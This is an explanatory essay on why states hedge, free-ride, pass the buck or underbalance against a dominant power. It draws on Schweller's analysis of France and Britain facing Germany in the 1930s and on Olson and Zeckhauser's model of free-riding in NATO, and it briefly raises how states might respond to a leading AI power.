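# Why states hedge, free-ride or underbalance against a dominant power, and whether they would do so toward an AI leader

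## Balancing, and what states do instead

In international relations, balance-of-power theory mainly predicts that when one state grows much stronger than the others, the others will arm or form alliances until no single state can dominate them. The practice goes back at least to 1454, when the Italian city-states used the Peace of Lodi to try to check the ambitions of the peninsula's five leading cities, as Luke Herrington notes in a review for E-International Relations. The American political scientist Kenneth Waltz set out the modern version of the theory in *Theory of International Politics* (1979).

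Many states that faced a stronger power did much less to balance against it than Waltz's theory predicts. Some left the work to an ally (free-riding), some joined the stronger side (bandwagoning), and some kept on good terms with everybody and waited (hedging). Governments now have the same choices when they face an AI leader, meaning a state whose companies or agencies control the most capable AI systems and can decide who uses them.

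### The prediction

Waltz began from anarchy, meaning that no government stands above states. No police force will reliably help a state under attack, so each has to look after its own survival. It cannot rely on another state's present goodwill either, because without an external authority, Waltz wrote in *Structural Realism after the Cold War* (2000), "a state cannot be sure that today's friend will not be tomorrow's enemy". A great concentration of power so endangers everyone else, whatever its holder currently wants. Waltz quoted Immanuel Kant, who held that a powerful neighbour can injure a weaker country merely by being powerful, before it acts. States that want to survive will therefore try to offset such power.

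States can balance against a stronger power in two ways. Internal balancing means building up arms or capacity at home, including the factories, taxes and research that support an army. External balancing means forming alliances. Waltz expected states to use both when there are more than two great powers. He thought such a world was harder to manage than one with two, because each government has to assess more rivals and guess how strong and united a coalition will be.

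Waltz claimed that balances tend to form in the system as a whole, not that every government will do its part. He granted that electoral worries sometimes lead governments to put off precautions they ought to take. One state that fails to balance therefore does not refute him. But if the theory allows for any number of such states, it predicts very little, and critics have pressed this point. The historian Paul Schroeder argued in 1994 that European states had often hidden from a threat or joined the stronger side, and that balancing was not their usual response. The political scientist Randall Schweller went further. According to R. McKay Stangler's review of his work for E-International Relations, Schweller thought the theory mistaken "in most instances", because real states seldom behave like the single-minded actors it assumes.

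### Power or threat

Stephen Walt amended balancing theory in *The Origins of Alliances* (1987), arguing that states balance against the most threatening state, which need not be the most powerful. In his account, threat has four parts. The first is overall power, such as population, wealth and armed strength. The second is proximity, which matters because armies and fleets lose strength over distance. *Grand Strategy: The Balance of Power* (2024), from the American think tank Defense Priorities, makes the same point and adds that the states nearest to each other have the most to fear from each other. The third part is offensive capability, meaning the ability to seize territory or coerce other states rather than mainly to hold ground. The fourth is perceived intentions, or what other governments believe the strong state means to do.

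Unlike Waltz's version, the amendment readily explains why weak states often ally with the world's strongest power against a more threatening neighbor. Walt examined the alliance choices of Iran, Turkey, India and Pakistan and found that threat accounted for them better than power alone.

Explanations based on perceived threat are hard to test, however, because intentions can't be measured even roughly, as power can. An analyst who sees a state fail to balance can always conclude that it must not have felt threatened, which makes the argument circular. Analysts can avoid this by establishing what a government feared from evidence other than its response, such as intelligence assessments, war plans, cabinet minutes and what ministers told each other before they had to choose.

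### One state and a strong neighbour

Suppose a country of nine million people, Tarn, shares a land border with Korvia, which has five times the population and has doubled its army in ten years. Selmark, across the sea, is about as strong as Korvia and is also worried about it. The table lists the strategies Tarn's government might choose and the evidence a researcher would want before using each strategy's name.

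| Response | What Tarn does | Evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| Internal balancing | Builds up arms or capacity at home in order to check Korvia | Spending rises after Korvia's build-up and pays for forces suited to fighting Korvia |
| External balancing | Forms an alliance in order to check Korvia | A treaty obliges Selmark and Tarn to act if Korvia attacks, and their staffs plan for it |
| Bandwagoning | Joins Korvia, as the stronger or more threatening side | Tarn gives Korvia bases or diplomatic support and drops military ties with Selmark |
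| Buck-passing | Leaves Selmark to bear the cost of confronting a threat they share | Tarn's own papers name Korvia as a danger and count on Selmark to deal with it |
| Free-riding | Contributes little to a shared good, such as an alliance's defence, because others will provide it | Tarn enjoys the alliance's protection, pays less than its share, and cuts back when Selmark pays more |
| Hedging | Keeps useful ties with both powers and avoids firm commitment to either, as insurance while their intentions and strength are uncertain | Steps towards one power come with offsetting steps towards the other, and Tarn declines binding pledges |
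| Nonbalancing | Does not balance, because it sees no threat, is too weak to matter or gains from Korvia's position | Assessments find no danger, or find that nothing Tarn could afford would change the outcome |
| Underbalancing | Fails to balance, or does so inadequately, against a dangerous aggressor that cannot be appeased, when Tarn's own effort is needed to stop it | Korvia meant to attack and no concession would have satisfied it; Selmark could not have stopped it alone; Tarn did too little |

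A defence budget alone shows very little about whether a state is balancing, because the purpose of the forces matters more than their cost. Tarn may be arming to fight rebels in its own hills or to keep a shipyard open, and neither is balancing against Korvia.

Low spending is just as ambiguous, since it fits half the rows. A useful test is whether Tarn spends more after Selmark withdraws. If Tarn had been free-riding or passing the buck, it was relying on Selmark's effort and now has a reason to spend more, which it would lack if it saw nothing to fear in Korvia. The test doesn't separate free-riding from buck-passing. Free-riding requires a shared good for Tarn to draw on, such as an alliance that protected it, while buck-passing requires only a common enemy and no formal agreement.

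Some writers define these categories differently. Stangler's summary of Schweller puts buck-passing under nonbalancing, along with diplomacy and keeping one's distance. That grouping blurs a useful distinction between a buck-passer, which sees the danger, and a state that finds none.

Since the late 1990s, analysts of Southeast Asia have increasingly used the term "hedging" for behavior that is neither balancing nor bandwagoning, though they still dispute how to define it. Kuik and Jamil (2024), in *The Feasibility and Future of Middle-state Hedging*, describe balancing as rejecting a rising power and bandwagoning as accepting it, and report growing agreement that neither word fits how middle-sized states have dealt with China. In practice, hedging is hard to distinguish from having no policy at all, because a government without a policy will also have ties with everyone without being committed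 to anyone. Offsetting moves made close together by the same ministers are better evidence that a government is hedging deliberately.

A state can also fit more than one row. Free-riding and hedging describe what a state does and why, while underbalancing also involves a judgment about the danger it faces. If Tarn hedges when Korvia has already decided to invade, and Tarn's army would have been decisive, Tarn is both hedging and underbalancing.

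### When too little is a mistake

Schweller popularised the term underbalancing in a 2004 article, *Unanswered Threats*, and a 2006 book of the same title. The book traced the behaviour to domestic politics, above all to divided elites, divided societies and insecure governments. Under his formal definition, which Stangler and Herrington both quote, a state underbalances only if it faces "a dangerous and unappeasable aggressor", its own efforts are essential to deterring or defeating that aggressor, and it does nothing or too little in response.

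A state is underbalancing only if every condition holds. If Korvia has no aggressive aims, Tarn saves money by keeping a small army. If Korvia wants one disputed valley and would then stop, handing it over may be shabby but could also be prudent. If Selmark can stop Korvia alone, Tarn may be a poor neighbour, but its inaction does not endanger the outcome.

A state that does not balance against a power that poses no danger to it is nonbalancing rather than underbalancing, and that may be entirely sensible. Schweller allowed for this when he wrote, in a passage that Herrington quotes, that other states may leave an overwhelmingly powerful one alone because they are too weak to do otherwise and, more important, because they see their own well-being as tied to its well-being. Herrington objects that the existence of such a power counts against the theory, since the purpose of a balance is to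 stop any state from becoming that powerful. The objection has force against Waltz but not against the definition of underbalancing, which concerns what a particular state ought to have done about a particular danger.

Summaries of the strict definition tend to omit two of its conditions, that the aggressor cannot be appeased and that the state's own effort is needed. The publisher's description of *Unanswered Threats* says only that underbalancing occurs when states miss dangerous threats, ignore them or respond in "paltry and imprudent ways", and Resnick's (2007) review of the book defines it in much the same words. Without the two conditions, the term fits almost any government whose policy later looked feeble.

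Hindsight makes this worse. Once Korvia's tanks have crossed the border, everyone knows that Korvia was dangerous and that concessions would have failed, so the label seems obvious. Tarn's ministers had to decide without that knowledge. Schweller admitted that without hindsight "it is often a very tricky business to infer intentions from behavior", but maintained that his framework could still serve as a guide in real time. Stangler was not persuaded, and he points to two claims that are hard to reconcile in the book's treatment of Neville Chamberlain, the British prime minister who sought a settlement with Hitler. Schweller first denies that Chamberlain's judgment came from misperception or naivety, and a paragraph later accuses him of hubris for believing that he knew Hitler's intentions.

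A state can underbalance and still win. Schweller also applied the term to Brazil and Argentina, which he thought were too divided to check Paraguay before the war of 1864 to 1870. Their victory in that war doesn't refute his claim, because better preparation might have deterred Paraguay from starting it, but this is hard to test. Stangler considers the chapter on this case the weakest in Schweller's book.

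States can also make the opposite mistake and overbalance, arming against a harmless power they take for an aggressor. According to Stangler, Schweller warned that this hostility can turn a rising state with limited aims into the enemy its neighbours feared. Waiting therefore has some value, since it may show what the strong state wants, but it is also risky if that state is growing. The book *Uncertainty, Threat, and International Security* treats this value of delay as one of the main influences on how states respond to a potential threat. A government that waits because the evidence is poor may have weighed the risks of arming against those of waiting and made a guess, so whether it underbalanced should be judged by what it could have known at the time.

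### The missing coalition, and the question of whom

The present debate grew out of a prediction that seemed to fail. The collapse of the Soviet Union in 1991 left the United States without an equal. Waltz and another realist, Christopher Layne, argued in 1993 that other great powers would rise as counterweights, as the theory implied, but no military coalition of major powers formed against the United States. This was a puzzle on Waltz's premises, because the concentration of power was obvious. It was less of a puzzle on Walt's, since a distant state that few governments expected to invade them might not rank high as a threat. Scholars have since offered several competing explanations. The missing coalition is not enough to show underbalancing, because the United States would also have to have been an aggressor that no concession could satisfy.

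The strong power differs from case to case. France and Britain faced Germany in the 1930s. NATO's smaller members faced the Soviet Union with the United States as their protector, so their thin defence budgets are little evidence of their attitude to American power. After 1991 the United States was itself the state that others might have balanced. In Southeast Asia the strong power is China, and the United States is the available partner. France did too little about Hitler, and sixty years later it joined no coalition against Washington. The two cases might look alike on a chart of alliances and arms, but France faced an invader only in the first.

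A state can respond weakly to one power as part of a strong response to another. Britain and France came close to war in 1898 over Fashoda, an outpost on the Upper Nile, but drew back. Layne argued, and Waltz agreed, that neither could risk fighting the other because both had to worry about Germany.

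## France and Britain facing Germany: divided elites and insecure governments

In the 1930s Britain and France had more reason than ever to worry about Germany, but until 1939 they did too little to stop it. After becoming chancellor in January 1933, Adolf Hitler rebuilt the German armed forces in breach of the Treaty of Versailles, sent troops into the demilitarised Rhineland in 1936 and annexed Austria in March 1938. That September, at Munich, Britain and France agreed to let him take the border districts of Czechoslovakia, and six months later he occupied Prague. Few episodes meet Schweller's strict definition of underbalancing so clearly, because concessions did not satisfy Hitler and no other state in western Europe could have stopped him.

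Schweller looked for the cause inside France and Britain. He is a neoclassical realist, meaning he accepts Waltz's view that the distribution of power creates the problem a government faces, but thinks domestic politics decides how the government responds. "Structural imperatives rarely, if ever, compel leaders to adopt one policy over another", he wrote, as quoted in Stangler's E-International Relations review.

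### Willingness and ability

A state may fail to balance because its leaders do not want to, or because they cannot raise the money and troops. Schweller argues that elite consensus and elite cohesion mainly affect a state's willingness to balance, while social cohesion and regime vulnerability mainly affect its ability to extract resources such as taxes, recruits and factory output from its people.

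Elite consensus means that leaders agree that a threat exists, and on how serious it is and how to meet it. Leaders may agree on the first two points but not the third, for example because one wants an ally, another wants aircraft and the finance minister opposes both. They may also agree on a bad policy. Schweller conceded this, and Herrington quotes his remark that consensus is not necessarily "a sufficient condition for appropriate balancing behavior".

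Elite cohesion is the degree to which the political leadership is free of lasting internal factions. A cabinet can be cohesive even if it disagrees sharply about one foreign threat, but not if the same people oppose each other on everything, so that a politician's view of the threat depends on which domestic rival would gain from countering it. In Stangler's summary, Schweller listed five forms of elite division: domestic power struggles, opportunism by politicians seeking office, quarrels over which foreign threat ranks first, quarrels over which ally to choose, and disputes over resources sent to the periphery. In the worst case, some politicians collaborate with the enemy to advance their own cause.

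Social cohesion is the degree to which a society's groups are integrated and accept its institutions. People who don't accept them may evade taxes or refuse to fight. Regime vulnerability is the risk that voters, rivals or revolt will remove a government or a whole political system. A vulnerable government avoids new taxes because they might bring it down, and it may also fear that an army large enough to deter a neighbour could stage a coup. Herrington points out that balance-of-power theory takes the capacity to extract resources for granted. The theory therefore treats two equally rich countries alike even if only one can collect the money.

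In this account, Waltz's prediction holds as a special case. A state with united leaders, an integrated society and a secure government behaves roughly like the single actor he assumed, so it should balance when a dangerous neighbour appears. The less a state fits that description, the less it should behave as he predicted.

Schweller combined the variables into five causal schemes, according to the publisher's summary of the book. Each is a chain from domestic conditions to a weak response. Stangler describes the third as combining social fragmentation and regime vulnerability in a state that may be close to falling apart.

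A hypothetical case shows how that causal chain works. Suppose a third of the people in Tarn, a small country next to Korvia, speak Korvian, and Tarn's government took office after a disputed election. When Korvia doubles its army, Tarn's generals ask for conscription and a new tax, but the Korvian-speaking districts refuse to send recruits. A secure government could send in the police or buy the districts off. This one expects to fall if it sends in the police, and it lacks the money to buy the districts off. It also can't be sure whom the new conscripts would obey. Ministers who privately regard Korvia as a mortal danger therefore drop the tax and order only a few patrol boats, so Tarn underbalances even though its leaders judged Korvia correctly.

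Schweller also allowed for misjudgment, which that example leaves out. He illustrated it with the German invasion of the Soviet Union in 1941, arguing that leaders who badly want to avoid war "process information in ways that make war appear far less likely". This psychological explanation is plausible for Stalin, who dismissed repeated warnings of the attack, but it fits awkwardly with a theory based on political division. Stalin had killed or imprisoned his rivals, and no parliament, coalition partner or electorate could have stopped him from ordering mobilisation.

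Schweller's theory also depends on the kind of state that is rising. He sorted rising powers by how much of the existing order they want to change and how willing they are to take risks. Concessions may satisfy a power with limited aims, but they only strengthen one with revolutionary aims. Schweller thought that governments often mistook one kind for the other, with disastrous results.

### France: three camps and thirteen premierships

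France is Schweller's best case. Its politicians fell into three camps over Hitler, which Herrington calls the optimists, the realists and the pessimists. The optimists thought he was only posturing. The realists thought that only the threat of war would restrain him. The pessimists agreed that he was dangerous but were ready to let him have eastern Europe if that kept the peace in the west. The realists and pessimists therefore saw the same threat but disagreed about an alliance with Poland or Czechoslovakia, which the realists thought would contain Germany and the pessimists thought would drag France into a war.

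No French camp held office long enough to impose its view. Thirteen premierships began between Hitler's appointment and the outbreak of war in September 1939, counting each return of a former premier separately, and three of them were Édouard Daladier's. Counts of French governments vary because some treat a reshuffled cabinet under the same premier as a new one. There was somewhat less confusion than the turnover suggests, because the same ministers kept returning in different posts and Alexis Léger remained the senior official at the foreign ministry from 1933 to 1940.

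French society was even more divided than its parliament. On 6 February 1934 right-wing leagues rioted near the Chamber of Deputies, and the government resigned the next day. Two years later the Popular Front, an alliance of Socialists, Communists and the centrist Radicals, won the general election, and workers occupied factories across the country. Léon Blum became France's first Socialist premier. Some conservatives now feared communism at home more than Germany. Much of the left distrusted the generals, and many on the left were pacifists. Investors moved their money abroad, which made it harder for Blum to borrow, including for arms.

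All of this weakened France's existing alliances. France had signed treaties with Poland, Czechoslovakia, Romania and Yugoslavia in the 1920s and a pact with the Soviet Union in 1935. The eastern treaties could deter Germany only if France was ready to attack from the west when Germany moved east, but the French army was preparing to fight from behind the Maginot Line fortifications. The Soviet pact had no military agreement to put it into effect, largely because French conservatives and many officers did not want one. The allies also distrusted one another. Schweller concluded that elite fragmentation had left France "politically incapable of choosing sides". According to Herrington, he judged French policy to be a mix of balancing, buck-passing, bandwagoning and appeasement.

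The Rhineland crisis is a good test of how much the domestic explanation adds. When German troops marched in on 7 March 1936, France had a caretaker government and an election seven weeks away. Calling up reservists would have been expensive and unpopular. Schweller's theory predicts that such a weak government would not act, and it did nothing beyond protesting and taking some precautions on the frontier. But ministers had other reasons for holding back. Their generals, who overestimated German strength, had no plan for a limited operation and warned that expelling the troops might require mobilisation. Britain made clear that it would not help. A popular and united French government might also have hesitated on the same advice.

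French rearmament only partly fits the theory. In September 1936, a few months after the strikes, Blum's government approved a four-year arms programme of 14 billion francs, more than the army had requested. Deep social conflict did not prevent this decision, but it did more to obstruct the programme itself, because capital flight limited borrowing and the new forty-hour week slowed the factories. The small, old-fashioned aircraft firms would have been a problem under any government. In late 1938 Daladier, governing by decree, lengthened the working week and broke a general strike. Money returned to France, and aircraft production rose steeply in 1939. This supports the half of Schweller's theory that concerns extraction better than the Rhineland crisis does, because the same country facing the same enemy produced more weapons once its government was stronger. But Munich had also frightened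 people, so the stronger government may not explain all of the increase.

### Britain: the budget, the bombers and Moscow

Schweller wrote that British leaders "refused to put at risk their ability to stabilize the domestic political system". After the losses of the First World War and the Depression, voters wanted jobs, houses and pensions. Ministers thought a rapid arms build-up would threaten economic recovery and social peace. Herrington presents this as a deliberate choice of internal stability over external security. Alliances also looked dangerous because they would have exposed British domestic policy to foreign partners' demands.

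The Treasury argued that if Britain armed too fast, it would import more raw materials and export less, and would use up the gold and foreign currency it needed for a long war. A defence review at the end of 1937 under Sir Thomas Inskip, the minister for the co-ordination of defence, treated economic stability as a fourth arm of defence beside the navy, the army and the air force. It ranked protecting Britain from attack as the services' first task, followed by protecting the trade routes and the empire, and put helping to defend the territory of wartime allies last.

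The air force and anti-aircraft defences therefore got money that the army did not. In the spring of 1938 Britain offered France at most two divisions at the start of a war, and refused to promise even those. Schweller regarded the air programme as a half measure because it might stop bombers from reaching London but could not stop Germany from taking Czechoslovakia.

By then most British leaders agreed that Germany was a threat but disagreed about what to do. Chamberlain, who became prime minister in May 1937, rearmed while seeking a settlement. Winston Churchill, a Conservative outside the government, called for a grand alliance with France and the Soviet Union. Stangler notes in his account of the book that Chamberlain also had a political stake in the outcome. A peaceful settlement would have been a personal triumph and discredited his critics in his own party.

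Britain kept its distance from Moscow for practical reasons as well as self-interested and factional ones. Many Conservatives detested communism, but the Red Army's value was also uncertain, because Stalin had executed much of his senior officer corps in 1937 and 1938. The army could reach Germany only through Poland or Romania, and neither wanted Soviet troops on its soil. Britain and France opened talks with Moscow in 1939, after Hitler took Prague, but they negotiated slowly, and on 23 August Stalin signed a pact with Hitler instead.

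Britain fits the theory less well than France. Its society was not as fragmented as France's, its constitution was in no danger, and the governing coalition won a large majority in 1935. Three of Schweller's four variables do not look especially bad, so on a plain reading of the theory, Britain should have balanced sooner. Schweller explains the delay by arguing that British elites agreed to put domestic stability first. That may be historically correct, but it does not support the claim that division causes underbalancing, because these leaders broadly agreed and still chose a weak response.

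Public opinion was also less hostile to force than ministers sometimes claimed. In the Peace Ballot, a private poll of more than eleven million people held in 1934 and 1935, nearly three in five supported military measures, if necessary, to stop one country from attacking another. Respondents were thinking of joint action through the League of Nations, and they may not have wanted to pay for a larger army. Still, the result suggests that people would have listened to a government willing to argue for rearmament.

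### France compared with itself

Comparing France with Britain leaves many differences uncontrolled, including the English Channel. Schweller's second French case is more useful because the country and its main rival stay the same while domestic politics changes.

Between 1877 and 1898, he argued, France was too divided to balance Germany effectively. Herrington reports at least six groups among the elites, including supporters and opponents of colonial expansion, royalists and republicans, and Catholic clerics and anticlericals. Republicans and anticlericals feared that higher military spending would help the Church and the royalists regain their place in society, which could endanger the Republic. Factional disputes delayed the spending, and governments avoided foreign commitments that might upset the political balance at home.

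After 1898 royalists and the Church lost much of their political influence, so republicans had less to fear from a strong army. Colonial expansion slowed, and rapid economic growth gave the state more to tax. France then balanced Germany more actively. In 1904 it settled its colonial disputes with Britain in the Entente Cordiale, and in 1913 it lengthened military service from two years to three.

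The table compares the European cases. The French entries mostly follow Schweller's account. The entries for social cohesion in Britain, and in France after 1898, are looser inferences from the history.

| Case | Elite consensus | Elite cohesion | Social cohesion | Regime vulnerability | Response to Germany |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| France, 1930s | Low, with no agreed remedy | Low, with three camps on Hitler and a bitter split between left and right | Low | High for governments, and some feared for the Republic | Rearmament with delays, unreliable alliances and concessions |
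| Britain, 1930s | Late agreement on the danger, none on an alliance with Moscow | Medium, with Churchill's supporters a minority | Fairly high, with strong demand for social spending | Low for the political system, though ministers worried about voters | Air defence first, a very small army for Europe and appeasement until 1939 |
| France, 1877–1898 | Low | Low, with at least six groups | Low, with lasting conflict over Church and Republic | High, because republicans feared a royalist revival | Disputed army budgets, but an alliance with Russia from 1894 |
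| France, 1898–1913 | Higher | Higher, as royalists and clerics lost influence | Mixed, with disputes over the Church and labour | Lower | Entente with Britain and, by 1913, longer conscription |

The alliance with Russia is a serious difficulty for Schweller's comparison, because France made its most important move against Germany in the years when he considered it too divided to balance. One answer is that domestic division may hamper internal balancing much more than external balancing. A few ministers and generals negotiated the military convention with Russia in secret and never submitted it to parliament, whereas a larger army needed votes, taxes and recruits every year. The 1930s fit this explanation only partly, since the same quarrels affected both the arms budget and the pact with Moscow. But that pact, unlike the convention, was public and involved a communist state.

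Some facts from the later period also fit the explanation poorly. In 1905 the supposedly more united France cut conscription from three years to two, and it went back to three only after the Moroccan crises of 1905 and 1911 had made Germany look more dangerous. Walt's version of the theory explains that change through the threat alone. French cabinets also kept falling, with five men taking office as premier between June 1911 and December 1913. France extended conscription in those same years, so the number of governments a country goes through is a poor guide to whether it can arm.

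Schweller's case outside Europe is the War of the Triple Alliance, in which Paraguay fought Brazil, Argentina and Uruguay. He described Paraguay as extraordinarily cohesive, and the divisions that kept Brazil and Argentina from checking it fit his third scheme. Paraguay's leader, Francisco Solano López, assumed that Argentina was still as divided as it had been between 1852 and 1861. His invasion of Argentina led to the 1865 treaty that united his enemies. In his E-International Relations review, Herrington complains that Schweller spends too much of the chapter on Paraguay, which was trying to expand, and too little on the neighbours that were supposed to be underbalancing.

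### Passing the buck and buying time

In *Chain Gangs and Passed Bucks* (1990), Thomas Christensen and Jack Snyder had already offered an explanation of the 1930s that relies little on domestic politics. When there are several great powers, a threatened state may tie itself tightly to its allies because it can't survive their defeat, or it may leave the fighting to them and save its strength. Waltz's theory doesn't predict which it will do, so Christensen and Snyder added leaders' beliefs about war. If leaders think attackers win quickly, they can't risk waiting while an ally falls, and they bind themselves to it even when it is reckless, as the European powers did in 1914. If they think defenders can hold out for years, each can stand aside and let another state face the first attack.

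In the 1930s, memories of trench warfare led people to believe that defenders had the advantage. Britain expected the French army to hold off Germany, France wanted Britain and the eastern states to share the burden, and Stalin hoped that the capitalist powers would exhaust each other. The fall of France in six weeks in 1940 showed that all three had miscalculated.

This explanation fits the Soviet Union better than Schweller's does. A dictatorship without organised opposition made much the same choice as two quarrelling democracies, which suggests that something in their shared situation mattered. It explains less about the delays within France, such as those caused by capital flight and the fight over working hours. Nor does it directly explain why Chamberlain and Churchill disagreed, since both knew that France had a large army and a fortified frontier. The two explanations also overlap,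 because a government that cannot raise taxes has a strong reason to persuade itself that its neighbour will do the fighting.

A second rival explanation treats British appeasement as a strategy to gain time. Ripsman and Levy (2008), in *Wishful Thinking or Buying Time*, argued that British leaders understood the Nazi threat and did not expect concessions to prevent war. These leaders believed that the balance of power had already shifted in Germany's favour by the time of the Rhineland crisis, but that rearmament would reverse the shift by the end of the decade. It therefore made sense to postpone the confrontation. In a different version published the same year, Christopher Layne argued that Chamberlain hoped to deter Germany altogether, with bombers that could punish it and air defences that would deny it a quick victory. Germany would then face a long war, in which the British Empire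 had the advantage.

If either account is right, Schweller was wrong to call the priority for air defence a half measure, because it was central to a strategy. The budget figures can't settle this, since both sides accept that Britain spent on aircraft and neglected the army. The answer depends on what ministers thought the aircraft were for, and whether they expected concessions to bring peace or only delay war.

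The evidence on whether Chamberlain trusted Hitler is mixed. He kept rearming after Munich, which suggests that he did not trust Hitler fully. But he also told his cabinet he believed Hitler would keep his word, and Schweller's charge of hubris rests on that kind of confidence. Barros, Imlay and colleagues (2009) continued the argument in *Correspondence*, a reply to the buying-time thesis in *International Security*, the journal that had published it.

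Delay also has to help the state that delays more than it helps its enemy. At the time of Munich, in September 1938, most British fighter squadrons still flew biplanes. A year later Britain had hundreds of modern fighters and a working chain of radar stations. Over the same year Germany gained Czechoslovakia's tanks, guns and arms factories, and no longer faced a well-equipped Czechoslovak army on its flank. The delay helped the defence of Britain but badly weakened the defence of France. A strategy of delay could therefore achieve its aim of protecting the British Isles and still leave the wider coalition worse off.

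Ripsman and Levy's argument does not refute Schweller's, because the two partly answer different questions. Ripsman and Levy explain why ministers who expected their country to be stronger in 1939 would put off a confrontation in 1936 or 1938. Britain needed that time because it had fallen so far behind, which Schweller explains partly by the reluctance to tax, borrow and divert workers from civilian industry. But if ministers always expected war, Schweller is wrong to treat appeasement itself as a failure to face the threat.

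### How far the theory can be tested

Resnick called the book "a formidable first cut" at its subject. To apply the theory to other cases, researchers would need to set rules in advance for what counts as high or low on each variable. Without such rules, they could rate Britain as cohesive because of the government's majority or as divided because of Churchill's speeches, and those who already know that Britain appeased Hitler will be tempted to rate it as divided.

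Schweller also had only a handful of cases for four variables, which give sixteen combinations if each can be high or low. The variables also tend to change together. Interwar France scored badly on all four, so we cannot tell from its history which one did the harm, or whether any of them would have mattered alone. The same problem arises for France before 1914, because its politics and economy improved at about the same time as Germany became more threatening.

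Cohesive states that expanded too far are also hard to reconcile with Schweller's theory. If cohesion helps a state respond well to its surroundings, Paraguay should have been among the most prudent states of its day, but it attacked two much larger neighbours and was ruined. Nazi Germany and imperial Japan mobilised their societies on an enormous scale and provoked coalitions that destroyed them. Schweller's last chapter even presents the fascist state as the "exemplary mobilizing state", which Stangler found a curious choice. Cohesion seems to let a state make a greater effort without helping it judge where to direct that effort.

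The theory's claims about extraction are the best supported. A government that is afraid of falling, in a country where groups distrust one another, will struggle to turn wealth into forces, as France did between 1936 and 1939. The claims about willingness are weaker, because elite disagreement can be a cause of inaction but can also be a reasonable response to poor evidence about an enemy, and the two are hard to tell apart from outside. The British case supports the theory even less, because most of the choices that Schweller attributes to domestic stability also made some financial or military sense.

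Later neoclassical realists have studied other domestic influences, such as public opinion, the media, regime type and the state's capacity to mobilise resources. Adding variables worsens the problem of having too many unless researchers also measure them. They could measure some of Schweller's variables without knowing the outcome, by recording how long a defence request takes to become a signed contract, how often opposition parties vote for the arms budget, and how much revenue a new tax raises in the year after the government announces it. France in 1937 would probably look worse than Britain on contract delays and tax revenue. The order on opposition votes is less certain, because Britain's Labour Party voted against the defence estimates until that year.

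## NATO: why small allies spend less than large ones

In the 1930s Britain left most of the fighting on land to France. After 1949 western Europe relied on the United States in a similar way, but under the North Atlantic Treaty. In Article 5, NATO's members promise to treat an armed attack on one of them as an attack on all. During the Cold War the United States paid for most of the forces that deterred the Soviet Union, and it has complained about its allies' defence budgets for almost as long as NATO has existed.

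*An Economic Theory of Alliances* (Olson and Zeckhauser, 1966) argued that small allies would pay less than their share even if they were no less responsible than large ones. This happens as long as each government compares what another army division costs it with what that division is worth to it.

### Deterrence as a collective good

A collective good is one that people can enjoy without paying for it, or that one more person can enjoy at little or no extra cost. Deterrence within an alliance has both features. Once NATO was defending France and Germany, defending Belgium as well cost almost nothing. The other allies also could not easily leave Belgium out, because the treaty covered it and its fall would have strengthened the enemy.

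Suppose three allies, A, B and C, face the same enemy. Together they buy D units of defence, and each unit costs 1 to the ally that buys it. Each ally values the total at b ln D, where b is 60 for A, 20 for B and 10 for C. An extra unit is worth b/D to an ally, so each unit is worth less than the one before. An ally will pay for another unit only while b/D is greater than 1, so it stops buying once D reaches its own b.

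A therefore wants 60 units, B wants 20 and C wants 10. If A supplies 60, B and C already have more defence than they would have bought for themselves, so they contribute nothing. No other division lasts. For example, if B started by supplying 20, A would add only 40 to reach its target, and B, already protected by 60 units, would have no reason to keep paying.

An extra unit is worth 60/D + 20/D + 10/D, or 90/D, to the three allies together, so the alliance as a whole would do best with 90 units, 30 more than it gets. A pays the whole cost and receives two-thirds of the benefit.

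The missing 30 units would be worth about 24 to A, 8 to B and 4 to C. The total, about 36, is more than the 30 they cost, but no ally gains enough to buy them alone. If the three share the cost in proportion to b, paying 20, 6.7 and 3.3, each gains more than it pays. Olson and Zeckhauser recommended this kind of arrangement, in which allies agree in advance what percentage of each addition each will pay. The same problem arises in any joint project whose members choose their own contributions, including a shared AI programme.

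In practice, allies rarely contribute nothing, partly because free protection leaves a country richer and it may spend some of the gain on its own forces. Olson and Zeckhauser noted that in wartime a frightened government may not cut its forces at all, however much its allies add. Britain, for example, kept up its war effort between 1941 and 1944 while American strength grew.

A treaty also weakens the largest ally's bargaining position. Once that ally has promised to defend the others, it can't easily threaten to abandon those that underpay, and carrying out the threat would hurt it more than them.

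### The test on 1964 data

If larger countries value an alliance's defence more, they should spend a larger share of their income on it. Olson and Zeckhauser ranked 14 NATO members by gross national product in 1964 and by the share of it that went to defence. The United States ranked first on both lists, spending 9.0 per cent, and Luxembourg ranked last on both, spending 1.7 per cent. The rank correlation was 0.49 (1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relation), which was statistically significant at the 5 per cent level. For 1960 the correlation was 0.64. Differences in income per head did not account for the pattern.

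Portugal was the main exception. It had the second-smallest economy but spent the second-highest share of it on defence, because it was fighting to keep its African colonies. Without Portugal, the 1964 correlation rises to about 0.73.

Olson and Zeckhauser's best evidence comes from NATO's spending on common infrastructure, such as pipelines and depots. The allies paid for this by negotiated percentages, so they had much less incentive to leave the bill to someone else. In 1960 the United States had about 63 per cent of the 14 members' combined income and did about 74 per cent of their military spending, but it paid only 37 per cent of the infrastructure costs. Norway's share of the infrastructure costs was roughly four times its share of income. The same governments, facing the same enemy, divided costs very differently when the payment rule changed. The comparison is imperfect, as Olson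 and Zeckhauser acknowledged, because the infrastructure was in continental Europe and brought money to the host countries.

### Spending that protects only the spender

Portugal's colonial war illustrates the main amendment to the model, which is that military spending often yields private benefits as well as collective ones. An infantry brigade on a country's own border strengthens the alliance somewhat, but it protects that country far more than it protects an ally a thousand miles away.

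In the example, suppose C also values its own forces, d, at 6 ln d because they guard its territory. C will then buy 7.2 units even though A is protecting it, and A needs to supply only 52.8 to bring the total to 60. C now pays something, though still less than its share of the collective benefit would suggest.

Olson and Zeckhauser concluded that allies that distrust one another may contribute more, since they are also arming against each other. Greece has long spent heavily because of its rivalry with Turkey, a fellow member of NATO.

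The economist Todd Sandler and his co-authors developed the point into a "joint product" model, in which one budget produces both kinds of benefit. Nuclear missiles mainly deter, and deterrence covers everyone. Other weapons limit damage in a war where their owner puts them. In 1967 NATO adopted flexible response, a strategy of meeting an attack with conventional forces before resorting to nuclear ones. This made damage-limiting weapons more important and gave small allies more reason to arm. In this model, free-riding shrinks as private benefits make up more of the total.

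Plümper and Neumayer (2015), in *Free-riding in alliances*, doubted that the type of weapon matters so much. A protector with good defences of its own has less to fear from retaliation, which makes its promise to defend a small ally more believable, so the ally benefits even from weapons that seem to protect only their owner. They thought free-riding depends mainly on how far the allies' interests coincide. If an American government would fight for Denmark for its own reasons, Denmark can free-ride whatever weapons the two countries own.

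### Why later tests disagree

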